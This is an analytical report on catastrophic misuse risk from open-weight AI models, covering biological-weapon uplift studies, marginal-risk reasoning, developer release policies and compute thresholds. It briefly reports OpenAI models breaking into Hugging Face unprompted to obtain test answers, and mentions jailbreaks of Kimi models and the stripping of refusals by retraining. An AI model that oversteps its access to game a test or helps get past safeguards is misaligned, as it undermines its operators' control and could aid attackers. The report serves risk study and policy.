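Open models could matter more by giving destructive abilities to people who could not have acquired them before. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare partly because their long training teaches them a moral code. AI can provide the ability without the training. The argument is weaker for hacking than for medicine, since many criminals have taught themselves to hack without learning any professional ethics. Even so,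 a model could give similar skills to someone who wants destruction rather than money.

A cyberattack might cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. The 2017 NotPetya malware was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. A small group using an open model could release self-spreading malware that its members didn't fully understand and couldn't stop. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to attack it. They did little lasting damage because they were only trying to get the answers to a test and defenders shut them out within two days.

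## Biological and chemical weapons

Misuse of an open-weight model could most plausibly cause a global catastrophe through a biological attack, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Chinese open models do about as well as human experts on written virology tests, but these tests don't cover laboratory work. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with American AI models completed the work no more often than beginners with only the internet.

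### Why pathogens are the main concern

A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing many more people takes much more of the chemical. That is partly why Aum Shinrikyo's expensive sarin programme killed so few people. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the people first exposed. If each infected person infects two others five days later, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round (2²⁰), after 100 days. Immunity and changes in behaviour slow real outbreaks, but the World Health Organization linked about 15 million excess deaths to Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021.

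According to ZME Science's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction*, toxins can kill small groups of people but cannot cause a pandemic, so bioterrorism researchers worry mainly about agents that can. Help with a chemical weapon could easily pass California's legal threshold, but would be very unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

Defences against a new pathogen are also slow. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited much longer for a dose. Even those 11 months, a record, are longer than the two to eight months by which open models trail closed ones, and the vaccine makers knew which virus they were fighting.

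Few people want to start a pandemic, because it would probably reach their own country and supporters. That makes it useless to criminals and to most states and terrorist groups. The danger comes from the very small number of people who want mass death for its own sake or who expect to survive it.

### The steps from intent to release

An attacker has to get through several steps, and a language model could help more with some than with others.

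| Step | What the attacker needs | What a language model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A wish to kill on a huge scale | Little, though a hopeless plan may start to look feasible |
| Knowledge | An understanding of the relevant science | Explanations of specialist literature and answers to follow-up questions |
| Materials | A pathogen, equipment and supplies | Advice, but no physical goods |
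| Laboratory skill | The ability to carry out delicate procedures and notice when they fail | Troubleshooting from descriptions or photographs |
| Release | A way to start an outbreak | Help with planning |

For someone who already has the intent, let *k*, *m*, *l* and *r* be the chances of getting through the knowledge, materials, laboratory and release steps, each assuming success at the steps before it. The overall chance of success is

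*s* = *k* × *m* × *l* × *r*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice's chances at the four steps are 50%, 10%, 5% and 20%. The overall chance is then 0.05%. A model that supplied all the missing knowledge would raise *k* from 50% to 100% and double the total to 0.1%. A model that raised laboratory skill from 5% to 20% would quadruple the total to 0.2%, even though the novice would still fail at that step four times out of five. The potential uplift is therefore largest at the hardest steps, and even excellent help with an easy step adds little.

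In 2025 OpenAI warned that its models could soon provide "novice uplift", meaning they would enable people with limited scientific knowledge to create lethal weapons. Its safety researcher Johannes Heidecke was more worried about people copying known threats than about AI inventing new ones, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Copying relies mostly on published science, which language models learn from.

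### Written tests of Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did one. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that the model's dual-use abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researchers concluded that it might help malicious actors create weapons. The two closed models were only one to two months older than K2.5, so the capability lag in this area was much shorter than the four to seven months that UK AISI found in hacking.

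Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for an older Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Meta wanted to know whether its own open-weight coding model would add to the risk from existing ones, so it ran several open models on the same biology tests. For three of the tests, Meta lists human experts' scores beside the models':

| Test | What it covers | Human experts | Qwen3-Coder | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
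|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22% | 26% | 41% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of high-priority pathogens | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting common laboratory tasks | 33% | 39% | 47% |

The scores look low because the tests are strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones, so a guesser would be right at most one time in 16. Qwen3-Coder's lead over the experts is within the margin of error of seven to nine points. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests, all the models scored below human experts on questions about laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. The American gpt-oss-120b, which is also open-weight, did better than the Chinese models on all three tests.

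Qwen3-Coder did much worse on a test that gives no answer options and asks the model to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail. It found the mistake 12.5% of the time, the lowest score of the four models. An attacker in a laboratory would face this kind of problem more often than a multiple-choice question.

Qwen3-Coder refused none of the 1,681 multiple-choice questions that Meta used to test hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. It got 83% of the biology questions right and 66% of the chemistry questions. The lack of refusals is weak evidence about misuse, because an exam question is not a request for help with a weapon. Meta also did not retrain any of the models to bring out harmful abilities, which a skilled attacker could do.

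There is less public evidence about the newest Chinese models' abilities in biology. UK AISI and CAISI focused their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reported that testers had used prompts to get around two Kimi models' restrictions on the subject. This is evidence that the models will answer such questions, but not that their answers are accurate. Accuracy matters because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help an attacker and may waste months of their work.

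Tencent rated the biological risk of Hy4, a leading Chinese model from November 2026, as low because it judged that the model cannot turn basic biological knowledge into usable protocols, according to BigGo Finance. But this is the developer's own judgement, and Hy4 is weaker than the best Chinese models.

### Trials with novices at a computer

A model's test score doesn't show whether a person can use the information it provides. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI models and ordinary internet search. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks with or without AI.

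AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making their odds of a correct answer about four times as high (odds ratio 4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. This comparison may overstate how well novices did relative to experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

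The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. People who learn to use the models better could therefore gain more than these participants did, even if the models never improve. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

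AI did not help novices on one long virology task, where they scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this left the models little to add. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less certain. But if the explanation is right, much of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding the right information, and someone who already knows the literature would gain less.

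The models named in the study, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are all closed. The study also tested only work done at a computer.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

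The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

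Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further before they got stuck. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the 55% who succeeded without AI.

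If AI raised the chance of completing each of three successive steps by a factor of 1.4, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial. The estimated improvement for the three central tasks together was a factor of 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and the novices couldn't tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show hand movements. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

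The trial included no Chinese models. Participants could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the companies' safety classifiers, and the researchers blocked all other developers' models. The closest comparison to Chinese open models is GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5 overall, so the trial may indicate fairly well what the Chinese open models of spring 2026 could do for a novice. It is a poor guide to the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

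### Whether practical skill still holds attackers back

The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* notes that assessments of language models have ranged from serious alarm to the view that they are little better than an internet search. These assessments also go out of date quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* notes that a review by researchers from several institutions found no immediate risk in December 2024, four months before OpenAI concluded that its models were approaching its "high" risk level.

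Zhang and colleagues argue that high scores and weak refusals already amount to dangerous uplift. Expertise has historically been one of the main barriers to biological weapons. If a free model can provide expert-level knowledge and rarely refuses to, that barrier is much lower for everyone who downloads it. Zhang and colleagues want developers either to show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards before wide release. Developers who publish weights can't rely on safeguards, because downloaders can remove most of them.

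The other reading is that a lack of practical skill and materials still stops nearly everyone. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep samples free of contamination or spot unhealthy cells at a glance. Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may overestimate how much models help in a laboratory. Participants in their trial also had an easier task than an attacker would, because the trial provided the building, equipment and supplies, simplified some tasks and did not require them to combine the steps into one project.

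The laboratory trial is evidence against the first reading, at least for novices using 2025 models. Access to models improved the odds of success fourfold in tests at a computer, but only by an uncertain factor of 1.4 in the laboratory. The trial also suggests that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than assumed. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Nine of the 153 participants completed all three central tasks in eight weeks, and a determined attacker could spend much longer trying. A barrier that stops 94% of people is not enough if a very large number of them try, although few novices want to cause a pandemic and fewer could equip a laboratory.

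No one has tested either reading on people who have laboratory training but lack specialist knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and they may matter most. They can judge a model's suggestions, ask better questions and notice mistakes. Suppose such a person has a 50% chance of succeeding at the laboratory step and a 20% chance at the knowledge step. A model that raises the second figure to 80% quadruples their overall chance, from 10% to 40%, whereas supplying all the missing knowledge only doubled the novice's. The first reading is therefore more convincing for trained microbiologists than for beginners, though there are far fewer trained microbiologists.

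Automation could weaken the second reading. Tencent plans an "autonomous science lab" that would run complex experiments from start to finish. Its customers would need much less manual skill, although the operator could check their identities and orders. Control over materials would then matter more, because customers can't get them from a language model and sellers can refuse orders.

### Whether closing the models would help

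According to BigGo Finance, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Vince Yao Shunyu, warned that bioweapons may be a harder risk to manage than hacking and urged all Chinese and open-source developers to take both seriously. He still defends open release, arguing that openness can also strengthen defences.

Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba helped draft a report for the World Internet Conference in November that warned of major public health risks from AI systems that are getting better at designing pathogens. In October, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the United Nations that the combination of AI with biology and chemistry was making terrorist attacks easier. The warning no longer comes only from Americans arguing for closed models, though these statements add no measurements.

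Yao's argument is weaker for biology than for hacking. A company can run an open model on its own code and fix a flaw within days. An open model could help scientists design a vaccine or a diagnostic test, especially in countries that American companies don't serve. But most of the time before a vaccine protects people goes to clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, which a better model speeds up much less. Many researchers could instead use a closed model through a programme that checks who they are. Tencent also has a commercial interest in open release.

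*When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of models with a dangerous level of biological ability, while the world still lacks good defences, would cause expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. This corresponds to about 100,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $1 million to $10 million each. To make up for this, the open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than a closed release of the same model. According to the essay, the benefits are probably not that large, though open weights might help with bigger problems later.

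The comparison assumes that a closed developer could prevent most of the misuse. This is optimistic, because novices easily got past the safeguards of closed models in the computer trial. The result also depends heavily on the estimated number of deaths. With 1,000 expected deaths a year instead of 100,000, the damage would be $1 billion to $10 billion, and an economic gain of about 0.001% to 0.01% would outweigh it.

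## Added risk and danger thresholds

The first premise of the case for openness is that each release adds little to what attackers can already do. This is often true of individual releases, but the additions accumulate. The second premise, that the models are still too weak to make a catastrophe likely, is hard to defend in biology. By January 2026, a Chinese open model did about as well on dual-use tests as closed models whose developers already considered them risky enough to need special safeguards.

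### Three baselines for marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defined marginal risk as the risk that an open model adds compared with closed models or older technology such as search engines. A model that explains a toxin no better than a textbook adds almost no risk, even if its answer looks alarming. To apply their method, an analyst picks a specific threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, and then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

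The evidence has improved since then, but unevenly. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues noted in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai.

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is *s*₀ in the formula for expected catastrophes. Suppose that an attacker's chance of success with a newly published model is 0.1%. The other figures in this table are invented too:

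| Baseline | Chance of success with the baseline | Risk added by the new model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet and ordinary tools | 0.01% | 0.09 percentage points | The effect of having a capable language model at all |
| A closed model with its safeguards on | 0.05% | 0.05 percentage points | The effect of escaping filters and account bans |
| The best existing open model | 0.08% | 0.02 percentage points | The effect of this particular release |

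The laboratory trial with novices used the internet as its baseline. If the baseline is closed models, the result depends on how well their safeguards work. A developer deciding whether to publish today has good reason to use the best existing open model as the baseline, because attackers already have it. But that comparison usually gives the smallest figure, and it leaves out all the risk that earlier open releases added.

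### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with both closed and open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to the risk from copies that other people retrain. Wallace and colleagues therefore retrained the model for harmful uses themselves. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million worth of computing, who could retrain a model of this quality but couldn't build one from scratch.

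The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did no worse on general science questions. They then trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser, using expert material along with laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes. On one set of long written questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts. But the retrained version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

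The comparison models included three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Clearly better than the other open models |

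SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. In hacking, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a model OpenAI considered well below its danger threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

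Releasing gpt-oss probably added even less risk than OpenAI's study measured, because OpenAI neither retrained the Chinese models nor gave them the same tools. For the same reason, the study understates what a skilled attacker could already do with R1-0528 or Kimi K2. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and judged it against a threshold it had set itself, but few developers have tested their own models as rigorously.

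The study also gives some evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had made no such cut. Reducing the training text on a subject apparently limits a model's ability in it much less than removing that text entirely.

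### When Chinese models reached the biology threshold

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if the model could give novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold for people with a basic technical education. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards on 22 May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed that threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology when it released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025.

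Chinese open models trail closed ones by two to eight months. Closed models reached this level between late May and mid-July 2025, so the lag suggests that a Chinese open model reached it between late July 2025 and mid-March 2026.

Direct tests fit this estimate. In August 2025, R1-0528 was slightly behind o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic had treated these two closed models as potentially over their biology thresholds and applied the corresponding safeguards. These results are consistent with Chinese open-weight models crossing the threshold in the second half of 2025 or in January 2026, but they come from different tests and can't establish the month.

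If the threshold for frontier risk is the level at which closed developers added stronger safeguards, then the claim that Chinese models stay below it is out of date. It is less certain that these models can help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI added their safeguards as a precaution, and the laboratory trial found that closed models from about that time gave novices no clear benefit. Those closed models may have been safer than their developers feared, and if so, a Chinese model that matched them would be too.

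But the precaution was only possible for closed models. When Anthropic and OpenAI weren't sure, they could put classifiers in front of their models and wait for better evidence. Moonshot lost that option when it published K2.5's weights.

### Judging models by ability instead of lag

*Red Lines*, Daniel Remler's June 2026 assessment for the Center for a New American Security, argues in part against judging danger by how many months Chinese models trail American ones. If a Chinese model can run a cyber campaign by itself, Remler argues, it threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better. Governments that watch only the gap will become complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks. The same reasoning applies to a global catastrophe, since a model that is six months behind is safe only if the leading models of six months ago were safe.

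To apply this to hacking, Remler matched scores on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, to approximate danger levels, from basic exploitation through multistep attacks to complex autonomous operations. He judged that DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could do routine security testing but needed a person's guidance for complicated attacks. GPT-5 could do some of a midlevel operator's work without help, and Remler expected Chinese models to reach that level during 2026. Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in July, which suggests he was right, although it succeeded in only one run out of ten.

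The levels are less precise than they look. Several testers produced the scores using different tools for the models, and a model with better tools scores higher on the same challenges. Scores on short puzzles also can't show exactly when a model becomes able to attack a defended network.

Remler was more cautious about biology. DeepSeek-R1 had outscored human virologists on a written test, but the most rigorous studies of how AI could help with biological weapons had left out Chinese models. He considered it unclear how these models' abilities translated into misuse. He also found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentioned testing for biological risks. Months later, in November, Tencent reported such an assessment for Hy4.

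The main difficulty with absolute measures is deciding how much ability is too much. Comparing a model with existing ones avoids that decision.

### Why open weights may need a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed one. They consider four factors together:

- the setting in which people use the model
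- who might cause harm with it
- what the model can do
- how well society can withstand the harm

Publishing the weights makes the first two worse even if the model stays the same, because no one can monitor its use or exclude dangerous users. Publishing them also raises the third, because attackers can retrain the model to be more capable than it was in the developer's tests.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a closed developer's filters and bans stop nine out of ten harmful attempts, and one in 1,000 of the rest succeeds, so that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds overall. If the developer published the weights, no attempts would be blocked, so keeping the same overall rate would require a model weak enough that only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If attackers could also double their chances by retraining the model, the limit for the model as released would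 be one in 20,000, which is 20 times stricter than the closed model's limit of one in 1,000.

The difference shrinks if closed models' safeguards let some attempts through. If filters stop only half of all attempts, the same calculation gives a limit four times stricter. Red-teamers have found hundreds of jailbreaks for leading closed models, so the true factor for persistent attackers may be nearer the lower figure. Tse and colleagues also expect the cost of running and retraining the largest models to concentrate the danger among well-resourced actors, at least until one of them publishes an unsafe copy.

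Openness can improve the fourth factor by giving defenders the same models as attackers. The framework would therefore allow more capable models in a society with good cyber defences or compulsory screening of DNA orders.

Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be, and recommend judging the four factors together. Their argument is still notable because Z.ai is known for publishing weights and has a commercial interest in lenient rules. The framework sorts releases into three zones: green for full publication, yellow for restricted or staged release, and red for suspended release. Its example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai gave first to vetted security partners and then to API customers before releasing the weights to the public.

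The framework recommends only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for releases well below the closed frontier. This fits poorly with fixed limits, because as the frontier rises, models well below it will become more capable and may eventually be dangerous in their own right.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which models to release. Before then, it had routinely published the weights of its leading models. Under the policy, a model approved for DeepSeek's website and API needs a separate approval before the company publishes its weights.

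DeepSeek's staff rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and they don't use an overall ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). A model with mediocre average scores can therefore still get a high rating for cyberattacks.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
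|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

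Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without service-level safeguards, since people who download it won't have them. The testers establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in an open release reduce the risk enough. 刘 reported that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is less reassuring for open weights, because a user can retrain the model to change its inclinations. At L2, the company prefers safeguards that keep working after release, according to 程, which in practice means those built into the weights.

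For the red-line analysis, the absolute part of its policy, DeepSeek uses red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It considers the setting, the likely attackers and the model's abilities, and doesn't release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts.

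It is unclear whether the policy is still in force. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies users had saved. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews covered the policy the next day without mentioning its removal. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or taken it down to correct it after developers worried that the company was abandoning open weights.

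### How small additions add up

DeepSeek's L1 is a purely relative test. A model passes if it is weaker than the strongest open model in each risk area, however dangerous that open model is. L2 adds an absolute test, but a developer that relied on marginal risk alone would publish even an L2 model if it were only slightly stronger than the last one. Critics of marginal-risk rules point out that each release raises the baseline for the next and nothing lowers it again.

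Suppose that an attacker's chance of success is 0.01% at the start, and that ten successive open models each multiply it by about 1.26. Under a rule that allows increases of up to 30% over the best existing open model, a developer could publish all ten:

| Release | Chance of success | Added to the previous model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013% | 0.003 points | 0.003 points |
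| 3 | 0.020% | 0.004 points | 0.010 points |
| 6 | 0.040% | 0.008 points | 0.030 points |
| 7 | 0.050% | 0.010 points | 0.040 points |
| 10 | 0.100% | 0.021 points | 0.090 points |

No single release adds more than about 0.02 percentage points to the chance that an attempt succeeds, yet together the releases make success ten times as likely. If ten people each attempt a catastrophe, the last release adds about 0.002 expected catastrophes and the whole series adds 0.009.

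Developers already use one another's models as baselines. OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because it was only a little ahead of Chinese open models. Meta then compared its own coding model with gpt-oss. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared Beam with 12 open models, including gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Eight of the 12 came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Beam's developers cited these comparisons, along with outside evaluations, in rating its effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. That rating may well be right, but the same comparison a year earlier would have included none of these Chinese models and might have made Beam look like a large advance.

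A developer can fairly reply that holding back alone would achieve little. If a rival will publish a similar model two months later, withholding this one delays attackers by only two months. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them holds back. Defences may also improve between releases, especially against hacking, so an attacker's chance of success need not rise as steadily as in the example.

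Developers can at least track the total added risk by measuring each model against a fixed baseline as well as the latest one. DeepSeek's policy requires its staff to record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk, 程 reported. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review regularly whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

### Whether a red line would stop the ratchet

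An absolute limit stops the ratchet if developers apply it to every release. With a red line at a 0.045% chance of success, a developer in the example could publish the first six models but not the seventh. The series would then add 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.09.

That result depends on accurate measurement. If testers underestimate every model's chance of causing a catastrophe by half, perhaps because they didn't retrain it as an attacker would, the seventh, eighth and ninth models also appear below the line. Only the tenth, with a true chance of 0.1% and a measured one of 0.05%, fails the test. This is a reason to require a safety margin, as DeepSeek does at L3, and to test retrained copies, as OpenAI did. But nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so in practice a red line has to rely on test scores and expert judgement.

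DeepSeek's policy also leaves a gap at L1, where press accounts mention no red-line analysis. If another company published an open model that crossed the red line in biology, DeepSeek could rate a slightly weaker model L1, even if that model also crossed the line. DeepSeek could still withhold the model under its general rule against unacceptable risk, and the extra harm from releasing it would be small if attackers already had the stronger one. But to keep one careless developer from weakening everyone else's limit, developers would have to apply the red-line analysis at every level, and the major open-weight companies would have to agree on roughly the same lines.

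### Who checks

For now, DeepSeek mainly checks itself. ChinaTechNews reported that its evaluators work separately from the teams that manage releases, but the committee that approves the weights consists of company staff. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Model cards are supposed to summarise the results and give the reasons for release, so outsiders would see the conclusion but might not be able to check it. 刘 doubted whether companies in such a competitive industry would keep strictly to their safety promises when these conflicted with commercial interests.

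The choice of tests alone can change a model's risk rating. Different tests led DeepSeek and CAISI to estimates of V4 Pro's lag that were about six months apart. A company wants high scores when advertising a model, but when rating its risk, the company has a reason to prefer tests on which the model does badly. A difference of a few points could decide whether a model is rated L2 or L3.

Concordia AI provides some outside checks. It monitors models from 15 leading developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and warned in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent verification. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia to evaluate the August version of V4 Pro, and Concordia published its results, including shutdown tests, on 25 November. The results give the public evidence beyond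 DeepSeek's own claims. But DeepSeek had published the weights three months earlier, so the evaluation came too late to stop that release, though it could still inform users and later releases.

Public scrutiny can change what developers do. *Red Lines* reports that refusal rates on harmful biology questions fell when Chinese companies moved to reasoning models, from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem. This recovery matters less for open weights, since users can remove refusals. Remler also suspects that the companies worked more on raising their scores than on improving their methods.

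Remler wants the US Department of Commerce to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June the department had published only three, all of them weeks or months late. Even a 72-hour assessment could only warn defenders, not prevent the release. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that outsiders can check a model before its weights are public, but neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot from releasing them.

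## Whether open releases undermine compute-based governance

Controlling chips can slow the training of stronger models and could help states check one another's promises, but it can't stop a capability from spreading once someone has published the weights. The fifth premise of the case for alarm, that compute governance cannot stop the misuse of open models, is therefore largely right about existing models, but governments can still influence which models come next.

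### What compute governance relies on

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through compute because chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply a customer, and regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. Only a few companies can design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print them.

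The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules several times. Nvidia responded to the first version by selling Chinese customers the H800, a chip with slower links to other chips.

Training-compute thresholds give developers extra duties when they train a model with more than a set number of operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes two American thresholds. A presidential order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than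 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents.

Cloud providers can check who their customers are and report very large training jobs. Without such checks, a company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them abroad. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024.

Thresholds also need accurate compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on what developers reported and had no independent technical way to verify it.

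### How DeepSeek-V3 stayed below the thresholds

A standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each of those parameters takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust the weights.

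DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the model from which DeepSeek built R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The mixture-of-experts design made the difference. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold.

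DeepSeek's reported chip use fits this estimate. The company used 2.66 million H800 hours for the main training stage, so each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, well within the H800's rated speed. With 2,048 chips, that stage took less than two months.

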